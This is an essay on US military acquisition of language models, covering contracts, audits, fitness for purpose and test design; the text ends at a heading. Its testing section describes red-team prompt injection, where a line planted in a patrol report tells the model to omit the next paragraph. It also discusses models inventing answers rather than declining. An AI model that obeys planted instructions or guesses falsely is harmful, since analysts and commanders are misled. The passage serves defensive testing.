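# What defense acquisition should require before adopting general-purpose language models

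## How armed forces buy general-purpose language models

A general-purpose language model is an AI model that a company has trained on very large amounts of text and that people can use for many tasks, such as drafting letters, summarizing reports, translating and writing software. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok all run on such models. Since 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has bought access to them on a large scale, first for office work and then for networks that carry secret intelligence and plans. A military buyer of a tank or a radar usually starts from a need and pays a contractor to meet it. A language model is already on the market, built for general use and shaped by a vast number of civilian customers. The military buyer has to work out what to require before using it,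 which depends a good deal on what it is buying and from whom.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that turn incoming text into outgoing text. Armed forces field the model only as part of a system that also includes its instructions, data connections, software tools, interface and users.

The system around a model can matter as much as the model itself. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an anonymous US official said that what would be four hours of work on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official blamed the Pentagon's AI portal, which gave this user no interface for other software to call the model, no way to build agents (programs in which a model carries out a chain of steps) and no access to the user's inbox.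 The models at home and at work also differed, so the comparison is loose, but the complaint is about the missing connections. Risk also depends on what a model is connected to. Good results from a model that fills in travel forms are little evidence of how safely the same model would work with a live link to a target list.

One difference between buying a general-purpose language model and buying conventional software is that the model's output varies from run to run. A language model writes piece by piece, and the software usually picks each piece partly at random from the likely candidates. Vendors can reduce the randomness, but small changes in the wording of a question still shift the answer. A tester who gets one right answer has therefore learned very little about how often the answer will be right.

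A language model's behavior also depends on data that the buyer has not seen. An engineer cannot trace a model's error to a line of code, as they could if a payroll program paid someone the wrong amount. The model's behavior comes from its training text and from later rounds of training in which the company favored some answers over others, and companies disclose little about either.

The vendor also keeps changing the product. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, lists "model drift", a decline in reliability over time, among the hazards in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). It reasons partly from the statutory definition of AI, under which systems keep learning from new data. That definition fits language models only loosely, since a deployed model does not ordinarily change its weights during use. The system changes when the vendor releases a new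 version or when someone alters the model's instructions or the data supplied to it. Either way, the system in use in September may differ from the one that passed a test in March.

Buyers of conventional software can usually list what the program must do and check each item, but nobody can write a complete list for a general-purpose language model because it will attempt almost any task. The other difficulties are not wholly new. Buyers of closed commercial software have never seen all of its code, and cloud providers change their services without asking customers.

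### Routes of purchase

The usual route is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's procurement rulebook. The agency defines its need, surveys the market, invites offers, compares them and signs a contract. It can agree to a fixed price if it knows its need well, or it may otherwise reimburse the contractor's costs. Commercial products qualify for faster procedures. Even so, leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that these contracts can take two years to award, long enough for several generations of language models to be released.

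Other transaction agreements are exempt from most standard federal procurement rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production, in part to attract companies that dislike government accounting rules or worry about their intellectual property. Contracting officials must decide which protections to write into each agreement, because protections are not included by default. GAO had found in earlier work that the agreements carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency. The leading AI companies began working with the Pentagon under these agreements.

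The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buyer, negotiates prices and terms once for the whole government, and agencies then place orders. In August 2025 it reported such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ordering this way is quick, but the agency gets terms it did not write. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a generative AI tool for disaster planning because a new contract would have missed their deadlines. They told GAO that the existing contract did not let them require the vendor to do any testing after the award.

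Armed forces sometimes acquire a language model without setting out to buy one, because it comes inside a product from an integrator, a company that builds models into larger systems. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which buys AI for the whole Department, said personnel could already reach commercial models through an Army workspace run on the company Ask Sage's product, the Advana data platform and the Maven Smart System (CDAO, 2025). Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) recounts that Claude came into use on classified networks as part of Maven, a toolkit from the software company Palantir. The program office, the government team that buys and manages the system, deals with the integrator and so has less direct access to the model developer's test results, rules on use and notices of change. In a smaller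 case, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that no requirement had called for.

### Who specifies, tests and authorizes

The program office is supposed to write the requirement, with help from the people who will use the system. The White House's Office of Management and Budget told agencies to involve specialists in cybersecurity, law, privacy and data at this stage, in April 2025 guidance that GAO used as its benchmark. The guidance also told agencies to test AI products before awarding a contract and throughout the products' life, using realistic data that the vendor cannot access. Some programs hire outside help with testing. The Army's Project Linchpin, which is building shared AI infrastructure, has a separate contract for test and evaluation services.

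A responsible official must authorize a system before it is deployed. In the Pentagon, the official does this by granting an authority to operate, accepting in writing the security risk of running the system on a government network. The Pentagon assigns networks and cloud services Impact Levels according to the data they hold. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems.

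The signed authority to operate settles a question about security. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined the Pentagon's portal. Such testing can show that data stay where they belong, but not whether the model's summary of a supply plan is right. The office or commander who acts on a wrong summary bears the risk. A buyer who treats the authority to operate as general approval has skipped checking the model's accuracy.

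### The American record since 2025

James Mazol, a senior research official, said at a conference that roughly 80,000 people in the Department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. They mostly used what he called "homebrew" models from the Air Force's laboratory and elsewhere (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

The turn to commercial models began with an award to OpenAI, announced in June 2025, for prototypes worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million of that at the start, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. On 14 July the CDAO presented the award together with others to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. A ceiling is the most the government may spend, and actual spending can be far lower. HigherGov's copy of the federal record, *HQ08832590012*, still listed OpenAI's agreement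 at about $2 million in March 2026, with its end date extended by a year to June 2027.

The terms of the contracts between the Pentagon and the AI companies became public only after a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of documents, many heavily redacted. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", a requirement so broad that almost any working product would meet it. They also promised access to their best models, briefings on how those models perform and where the technology is heading, comments on the Pentagon's AI strategy, training seminars and joint tabletop exercises. Google was to brief officials on how adversaries use AI.

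The Pentagon, in turn, may give the companies briefings on military missions and threats, its plans for future adoption, and benchmark datasets for military uses. A company that has the buyer's benchmark can train its model to do well on it, deliberately or not, which is why the budget office wants test data kept out of vendors' reach. It is unclear from the released papers whether the Pentagon withholds a separate dataset for testing.

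The agreements also have the companies forecast the risks of their own future models. The rationale given in the contracts is that these firms have experience making such forecasts and know what is coming next. This is largely true, since nobody outside the firms has used an unreleased model. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and that self-reporting is a conflict of interest. Her objection is a strong argument against relying on the forecasts alone, but a weaker one against requesting them, because a buyer needs the vendor's knowledge as well as someone else to check it.

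The released documents are incomplete, and the status of some is disputed. An amendment of 27 February 2026, covering OpenAI's work on classified networks, provides for company engineers to work inside military commands. The government completely blacked out its section headed "System Oversight". The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their equivalent documents for classified networks, which may contain one. The Pentagon and OpenAI also say that two of the released documents were only drafts. The Intercept (2026) points out that the request had asked for final, executed papers and that none of those released is marked as a draft.

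GenAI.mil followed in December 2025. This web portal gives about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models. It opened with Gemini for Government, which the War Department called "the first of several". *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) summarizes a memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone to log in and make the portal part of their daily routine immediately. The tools were cleared for Impact Level 5, and the War Department promised that a link to Google Search would make outputs reliable and sharply reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models confidently produce. Only testing on military tasks could confirm that. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models were added on 31 August 2026, with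 ChatGPT intended for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Uptake has been fast. On 22 September 2026, Mazol said 1.7 million people had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from another official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The portal cannot have had more users in one week than in total, so the two figures must come from different dates or count different things. Both measure adoption, not the quality of the work.

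On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026) ordering the whole Department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It sets up seven "pace-setting projects", including a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, the development of AI agents for battle management, and the extension of GenAI.mil to all classification levels. Each project has a single leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months. The CDAO is to measure deployment speed, usage and mission impact, and future funding will depend mainly on the last two. Separate orders cover waivers for tests and other hurdles, contract terms that allow any lawful use, benchmarks for objectivity, and delivery of new models within 30 days of public release. The strategy rests on the judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the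 risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend. That may be correct for drafting memos, but the memorandum applies it to everything from office work to "kill chain execution", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, where an error can do far more harm.

The Pentagon next turned to its classified networks, announcing agreements on 1 May 2026 to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The agreements cover eight companies, though some accounts count seven. The morning's release named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* page now lists all eight. xAI is not listed separately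 because it is now part of SpaceX, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) explains.

A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies with announced agreements were already on contract that day, while others were still finalizing details. The announcements gave no prices or availability dates. The companies also don't all sell the same thing. Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, joined as infrastructure providers, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also mentioned open-source suppliers as a new element.

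Anthropic had insisted on contractual limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that, regardless of the dispute, it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model". The Pentagon had by then held prototype agreements with four model makers for over a year, so such agreements evidently do not by themselves put a second working model on a secret network.

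### What the auditors found

GAO's April 2026 audit is the fullest outside review of how agencies buy AI. The auditors studied 13 acquisitions in depth: four each at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge and other officials at the Department of Commerce. They picked the cases for variety, so the findings do not generalize to all federal AI buying.

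The audit has further limits as evidence about language models. Only four of the 13 cases involved generative AI, and only one of those, the Air Force chatbot NIPRGPT, was military. The other Pentagon cases centered on image analysis for targeting and on AI infrastructure. All 44 contracts predate the July 2025 agreements, which the auditors examined only lightly. The audit is better evidence about government buyers' habits, which also apply when they buy language models.

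The main trade-off in buying AI is between deliberation and speed. An agency that starts from its own need can write terms to match, but this takes longer. One that takes what a vendor offers gets new capabilities sooner, but may end up with no AI-specific terms and therefore little protection against rising costs or falling reliability. Most of the contracts were for AI as a service, which the vendor supplies continuously. GAO found this often preferable to buying a finished product, since AI needs constant checking anyway. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated systems said that the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms did. GAO judged it too soon to tell which approach works best under which circumstances.

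Officials at all five agencies reported trouble in the same six areas.

| Area | An example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Veterans Affairs staff struggled to set criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. |
| Data and intellectual property rights | FEMA could not share a damage-assessment model's output with federal and state partners because it had not obtained the rights at the start. |
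| Time frames and contract approaches | Project Linchpin staff said that five years of development followed by maintenance does not fit AI. |
| Requirements and contract terms | The Maven targeting program began without well-defined requirements and could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables. |
| Testing and evaluation | Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. |
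| Pricing and overall cost | The Army rejected proposed license fees of about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, over $500 million annually for the fleet. |

Maven is the most instructive of these because its managers deliberately skipped the requirements to get new capabilities as quickly as possible. They found that moving fast at the start left them with less control later, so they wrote performance measures into the follow-on contracts. They also began giving several vendors small contracts and testing the results before committing to a large one. This suggests that careful buying need not be slow, although image recognition is easier to score than a written assessment because a tester can often check whether an image contains a tank.

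Cost has since become a constraint on language models too. According to Harper, CDAO head Cameron Stanley said in September 2026 that computing capacity was short across the industry and that the Pentagon needed models of "the right size and scope and shape" for each job.

Maven's lessons might have helped the next program office, but the Pentagon, Homeland Security, GSA and Veterans Affairs were not systematically recording what they learned from AI purchases because no policy required them to. Officials at every agency in the GAO study said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own. Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that scanned survey responses for signs of suicidal intent because it found the tool wasn't worth the extra cost. It recorded no lessons, although it had several other suicide-prevention purchases under way. The Pentagon set out in 2022 to produce a toolkit with standard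 contract clauses and evaluation criteria for AI, but the toolkit was still under development in September 2025. GAO recommended that all four agencies require their officials to collect such lessons and share them through a common repository. The Pentagon agreed in March 2026, but its one-sentence response did not include a date for carrying out the recommendation.

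## Judging fitness for a stated purpose

The requirement in the 2025 prototype agreements was too broad for a program office to check a product against. Fitness for purpose is a stricter standard, which a system meets when there is evidence that it does a stated task well enough, under stated conditions, given the consequences of its errors.

Buyers can easily mistake general capability, safety or legality for fitness. General capability is how well a model performs across many tasks, usually expressed as an average of test scores. A very capable model is unfit to sort a unit's maintenance requests if it has no access to the parts catalogue, while a mediocre model with access may do the job well. Safety concerns the harm a system might do, and a translation tool that declined every request would be harmless but useless. A staff officer who relies on a poor summarizer ordinarily breaks no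 law, so a contract that allows any lawful use does not establish that the model is fit for a particular one.

American policy already requires, in outline, that AI be fit for its purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a White House memorandum known as NSPM-11, President Trump ordered military and intelligence agencies to ensure that the AI they choose is "optimized for their intended use". The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". To apply these standards, someone has to write down what the task requires and the conditions under which the AI must perform it.

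### What a statement of purpose contains

The program office can do this in a short document, written with the people who will use the system. The entries below are for an invented tool that summarizes patrol reports for a brigade's intelligence staff.

| Element | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Condense the day's patrol reports to one page, with a link from each sentence to its source |
| Users | Intelligence analysts who have had training on the tool and can open the original reports |
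| Data | English-language reports from the brigade's own units, classified up to secret |
| Operating conditions | Headquarters network, up to 200 reports a day, one hour to check the result |
| Tolerable error | No more than one unsupported statement in 200, and one missed enemy contact in 500 |
| What happens when the model is wrong | The analyst corrects the page from the source and logs the error; if errors exceed the limit, the staff go back to reading every report |
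| Excluded uses | Target files, assessments of named individuals, reports in other languages |

Tolerable error is the hardest entry to fill in. It should have separate figures for inventing things and for leaving things out, because a system can rarely do one but often do the other. It also needs a comparison with current practice. Tired analysts miss things too, and a tool that misses fewer may be worth having even if its error rate looks alarming. Few offices will know their own error rate, so they may have to measure it first. The exclusions matter because users tend to assume that any use not ruled out is allowed.

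In 2024, Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army was spending much of its time asking "What problem are you trying to solve?" before deploying a language model, according to MeriTalk. The Army's written policy from that year requires less. Commands must describe a tool's purpose, users and capabilities when they seek approval to use government data to create or retrain tools on commercial networks. The policy does not require them to set an error limit or list excluded uses.

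### Why approval should attach to a use

One reason to approve specific uses rather than whole models is that error rates vary with the task and the conditions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 factual questions in six fields. Models from three different companies came top across those fields, so the overall winner was not the best choice for several of them. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) found variation within a single product. Microsoft's Copilot summarized a handbook and a mission report well, but later sessions were "a mixed bag", and the same question produced a different list of suggestions on another day. The study covered only a few tasks and used a model that is now old, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

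The second premise is that the harm from an error depends on the use. A model may be as likely to invent the date an enemy unit left a village as a date in a draft award citation. A sergeant who knows the right date can fix the citation in a minute, but the wrong date for the enemy unit may lead a patrol into an ambush.

A general score cannot establish that a model is fit for the buyer's purpose, because it averages over tasks that may not include the buyer's and does not account for what the buyer stands to lose. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second on the testing firm's general index and second for accuracy on the current version of the AA-Omniscience test. Yet of the questions Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a false answer to 59 percent. In the 2025 results, Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with modest general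 scores, was more reliable on facts than several newer models with higher general scores.

Approval should therefore apply to a system in a particular use. But this argument doesn't rule out blanket approval for a model that makes few enough errors to meet the limit for even the most demanding use, which would save an office a lot of paperwork. Hegseth's January strategy, a Department of War memorandum, is close to this view. It makes its 30-day deadline for new models "a primary procurement criterion", on the ground that models are getting "smarter and more robust every day".

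Language models are improving. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave false answers to 81 percent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, against Astra's 59 percent a year later, though the firm revised the test in between. But a model can improve on average and get worse at the one task an office depends on. The pace of improvement is a good reason to make approval quick. An office that has written a statement of purpose can check each new release against the same limits.

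### What a wrong guess costs

The AA-Omniscience test shows how a difference between models can matter greatly for one use and hardly at all for another. Its questions have short, exact answers, and models are instructed to answer only if confident. Jackson and colleagues define the "hallucination rate" as the number of false answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, including those it answered partly or declined. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis put this rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Astra's rate, published in November, was 59 percent.

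Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Of the other 200, the first answers 4 percent falsely, the second answers 59 percent falsely, and both decline the rest. The first therefore gives 8 false answers and the second gives 118. About one in every hundred answers from the first model is false, compared with about one in eight from the second, and nothing in the output marks which ones are false.

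When a language model guesses at missing details instead of leaving them blank, it matters a great deal in an intelligence summary. People read summaries because they have no time for the originals, so they are unlikely to notice an invented detail. Other staff may repeat it, and once it appears in several reports it can look corroborated. If the model had left a blank, the analyst would have known to look for the missing information. Guessing matters much less in drafting, because the writer usually knows the subject and will read the text before sending it. Some writers would rather correct a wrong guess than fill in a blank.

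Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, and this can reverse the ranking. Suppose the bolder model gets 900 questions right and gives false answers to 59 of the remaining 100, while the cautious one still has 800 right and 8 false. Jackson and colleagues subtract one point for each false answer, which puts the bolder model ahead, 841 to 792. An intelligence office might reasonably decide that one false answer cancels out ten correct ones, which would put the cautious model ahead, 720 to 310. The ranking flips when the penalty for a false answer is about twice the credit for a correct one. The test cannot determine the right penalty, because that depends on how the model will be used.

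The questions in AA-Omniscience cover business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences rather than military subjects, and were chosen to be hard. Models answer from memory, without documents or search tools, whereas a model writing a summary is given the reports. The test also does not check whether a summary omits something important. The 59 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of false statements in an intelligence summary. But the figures do show that highly ranked models can differ almost fifteenfold on a measure relevant to an intelligence office.

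### Uses that no office could list

Approval by use is harder to justify for a general tool that the Pentagon has given to everybody than for a summarizer in one headquarters. If one in a thousand of the two million weekly GenAI.mil users that Graham reported thought of a new use each week, the approving office would receive 2,000 applications a week. A U.S. Coast Guard message recommends an approved chatbot for award citations, meeting transcripts, ideas for operational plans, "complex questions and more". By June 2026, Pentagon officials were talking openly about using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, 2026). People discover many good uses only by experimenting, and an office that made them wait for permission would lose those uses or drive staff to their private accounts.

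The best reply is to approve classes of use. An office can sort most uses by asking whether someone will catch an error before acting on it, and how much harm follows if nobody does. Each class then has a default limit, and only the most dangerous class needs case-by-case approval. A scheme might look like this:

| Class of use | Examples | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting on a subject the user knows | Award citations, routine letters | Allowed if the author reads the text before sending it |
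| Condensing or translating a supplied text | Summary of a long regulation | Allowed with the original at hand, in languages the office has tested |
| Answering questions that the user cannot check | Contract law, an adversary's equipment | Allowed for finding sources; a specialist gives the answer |
| Feeding a decision to use force, or to detain, punish or dismiss someone | Target files, disciplinary cases | Barred without a statement of purpose and specific approval |

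Some institutions already judge AI use roughly by purpose. A guidance sheet from Canada's Department of National Defence permits staff to use AI on unclassified data for drafting, summarizing and translation, with expert review of translations. It rules out using AI to replace legal or military advisers or to verify critical intelligence. Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* encourages students to use AI to "supercharge, rather than replace" their own inquiry, which distinguishes between uses of AI within a single activity.

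The reply has several weaknesses. Users classify their own requests, often in a hurry and with an interest in getting the answer. The right class depends on where the output ends up, but the portal records only the request. Error rates can also vary widely within a class, for example between translating French and translating Pashto. And if one user in 10,000 each week let through a mistake that did real harm, two million users would produce 200 such mistakes a week, all in uses classed as low-risk. Classes are probably still the only workable default for a tool like GenAI.mil, but the office that runs it would have to sample how people use it and move a use to a stricter class when the sample shows problems.

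### What published US guidance covers

The military services' published rules distinguish mainly between types of data, and much less between types of use. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, a January 2026 message, opened GenAI.mil to all Marines, civilians and contractors on government equipment. They could enter controlled unclassified information but not health, personal or classified data. The Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, has since listed 36 categories of personal information that they may enter. The January message sets no limits on the tasks for which Marines may use GenAI.mil, a general-purpose tool, and makes each user accountable for checking the output. It lets Marines keep using other, specialized generative AI systems, but only "for their intended and approved purpose".

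Data security has driven earlier decisions as well. Garciga explained in Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025) that the Army blocked the Air Force's NIPRGPT in April 2025 because of how it handled personal and contract data. He had no complaint about its usefulness and called it "great for training".

The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) encourages commanders to promote these tools "for their appropriate use cases" but does not list any. It discourages bans, calls for testing in a controlled environment, and instructs users to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use". It has no risk tiers and refers commands to outside frameworks for assessing risk. The policy remains in effect until the Army replaces or rescinds it, and the Army appears to have done neither.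 A later memo (U.S. Army, 2025) added guidance on records and data protection.

The Army's recommended frameworks include the Pentagon's responsible AI toolkit, which gained a generative AI version in December 2024. (The contracting toolkit that GAO found unfinished is a separate project.) The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's (CDAO's) *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes a set of assessments for each stage of a project, with 33 tools added for generative AI. The toolkit includes a prescreening guide that helps a team decide whether generative AI suits its need. The guide is close to a fitness test, and it comes at the right time, before any purchase. CDAO presented the toolkit as a technical resource, however, so a program office can ignore it. The toolkit was still online in July 2026, but its standing is uncertain because Hegseth's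 January memorandum ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

*United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) comes closer to use-by-use approval. Units must register each pilot project on a form that describes the use case, and specialist teams are to match preferred tools to common uses. The January 2026 message still cites this guidance, but only on the user's duty to check.

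Until June 2026 there was also a national list of risky uses. The Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 came with a *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which prohibited some uses and required extra safeguards for others that it called high-impact. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance". The White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), that the old policy had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, consistent where appropriate with the civilian rules, which also single out high-impact uses. That policy determines whether military buyers again have a common list of high-risk uses.

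### Three hard cases

Suppose a base approves a chatbot for drafting letters, and within a month staff are asking it whether they may accept a gift from a contractor. The model is the same, but the users can no longer judge the answer, and a wrong one could end a career. The approval plainly does not cover this use, but the point where legal advice begins is harder to define. The Canadian sheet treats "interpretations of regulations" as work for advisers. Taken literally, that includes a clerk's question about travel allowances, and staff would ignore a ban that broad. A better limit would let the chatbot find and quote the regulation, and send any question about a person's rights or liability to a lawyer. If hundreds of people keep asking legal questions anyway, they have shown a need for a legal reference tool, and the office could write a statement of purpose for one and have military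 lawyers test it.

In the second case, a summarizer is approved to help analysts get through their reading, and someone pastes its output into a targeting file. The task has not changed, and perhaps the error rate hasn't either. But suppose a report describes a building as a command post, "possibly vacated in March", and the summary drops the last four words. The omission might matter little to an analyst skimming the day's news, but in a targeting file it could get the building's new occupants killed. The analysts' program office cannot foresee every place its summaries will go, so the targeting office needs its own rule that no machine-written summary enters a file without the original report attached. The Army's instruction to label documents made with generative AI would help the targeting office spot these summaries, as long as the label survives copying and pasting. Human analysts drop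 qualifiers too, and the targeting office should hold both to the same limit, but it can only do so if it knows which summaries a model wrote.

In the last case, an office approves a model for translating Arabic, and a unit uses it for Dari. Results in one language are weak evidence of how well the model will handle another, particularly one with far less training text, and military jargon adds to the difficulty. The users who need a translation are also the least able to spot its errors. But a unit with a stack of captured documents and no linguist on hand may have no better option. It could reasonably use the untested translation to decide which documents to send to a linguist first, but not to decide whom to detain. Software can help enforce this limit because it can usually identify a document's language and attach a warning before anyone reads the translation.

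## What testing is required, and when it can be waived

A program office has to test a system to find out whether it stays within the limits set in its statement of purpose, such as no more than one missed enemy contact in 500 reports. No single American rule appears to require every military buyer of a language model to run such tests. The Pentagon has detailed test policy, but some of it is advisory, and senior officials may waive most of the rest. The assessment framework that Congress has ordered is not due until June 2027.

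### The stages of a test program

A program office can begin with the vendor's test results, the failures the vendor has found, and the exact version and settings it tested. One setting, temperature, controls how random the output is, and a result at one temperature may not hold at another. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) sorts purchases by how much the buyer can see. An agency that builds its own model can inspect the training data and the weights. If it fine-tunes someone else's model (trains it further on chosen examples), it sees only the data it added. The buyer of an unmodified commercial model sees neither the training data nor the weights, and may get just one round of acceptance testing. The vendor's evidence is then useful mainly for choosing which models to test and where to look for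 failures. Public benchmarks lose their value as models approach the top score, and they rarely resemble the buyer's work.

The office should therefore write tasks that the vendor has never seen. For the patrol-report summarizer, it might take several hundred old reports and have experienced analysts mark the facts that a summary must contain. It should set the scoring rules before anyone sees an output, because testers are otherwise tempted to excuse near misses. According to *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper by a Navy lieutenant (Courtney, 2026), a Pentagon manual requires government test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Few buyers could verify this for a commercial model, since vendors disclose little about their training text, so reports that have never left a government network are the safest choice. If the office uses its tasks to improve the system's instructions,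 it needs a new set for the final score.

Red teaming tests how the system performs when people or programs try to make it fail, which ordinary tasks do not show. A tester might plant a line in a patrol report telling the model to leave out the next paragraph, then check whether the model does so. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also recommend testing with misspellings, unfamiliar jargon and ambiguous orders. For a search drone that takes typed commands, for example, they would check that the model does not turn "fly through the debris" into a flight path. Because red teams look for failures, their results show that a weakness exists but not how often users will run into it.

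The office then needs developmental testing, which checks the whole system against its specification. Even if the model summarizes well, the search tool may retrieve yesterday's reports, or the system may become very slow when forty analysts log on at once. For the summarizer, testers would load 200 reports in a day, confirm that every link opens the right source, and enter a report longer than the model can process. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a lot of published work on testing models but much less on testing whole systems or monitoring them after deployment, so an office will have fewer ready-made methods for system testing.

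In operational testing, typical users try to do their mission with the system in realistic conditions. The testers should choose the brigade's ordinary analysts, working at their usual pace, rather than the enthusiasts who volunteered for the pilot. Some analysts should work with the summarizer and some without it, on the same reports. Testers can also plant known errors in a few summaries and count how many the analysts catch. In the statement of purpose, the office assumed that an analyst would correct the page from the source. If analysts under time pressure catch only a third of the planted errors, this safeguard is much weaker than the office expected, however good the model is.

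Finally, a named official compares the results with the limits and approves the system, narrows its permitted use, sends it back for more work or rejects it. Courtney describes the "assurance case", a structured argument, supported by test evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for a specific range of uses. It should identify the version tested and list what nobody tested, so that an official who accepts a gap in the evidence knows about it.

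### What a clean run can prove

Suppose the summarizer processes *n* reports without a serious error. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n*, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a serious error support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is under 1 percent. Showing that it is under 0.1 percent with the same confidence takes about 3,000 such trials.

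The brigade's limit of one missed contact in 500, or 0.2 percent, needs 1,500 clean trials. At ten minutes to check each summary, that is 250 hours of an analyst's time. Any failure raises the number:

| Failures seen | Trials needed to support "under 1%" | Trials needed to support "under 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 475 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

A good system can easily fail a test that allows no misses. If the summarizer's true miss rate is one contact in 1,000, half the rate the brigade allows, it has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 1,500 trials without a miss. An office that requires a perfect score will reject many systems that meet its limit. It would do better to plan a larger test and decide in advance how many misses to allow.

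The arithmetic also assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the work the system will handle. Testers often stretch a small collection of reports by rewording the questions. If they ask 30 versions of a question about each of 10 reports, they have 300 trials. But if the model's success depends entirely on the report, they have in effect run only 10, and 10 clean trials only support a failure rate under 26 percent. The effective number is usually somewhere between 10 and 300. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between them. A correlation of just 0.1 cuts the 300 trials to about 77, which raises the bound from 1 percent to roughly 4. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same. The remedy is to collect more reports,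 from different units, months and kinds of incident.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest giving a model the same personnel report several times, with an identical prompt, to see whether it extracts the same name and comments each time. This measures how much the output varies for that report but reveals almost nothing about other reports.

A new version of the model weakens the bound further. Suppose an office runs 3,000 trials without a failure, 1,000 on each of three successive versions. It can combine them only if all three versions have the same failure rate, which it doesn't yet know. The current version's 1,000 trials support only the claim that its failure rate is under 0.3 percent. A fourth version would have no trials of its own, though its similarity to the earlier ones would be some evidence. The bound also doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because an adversary searches for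 an input that causes a failure, and a random sample of ordinary reports is unlikely to include it.

### The rules and whom they bind

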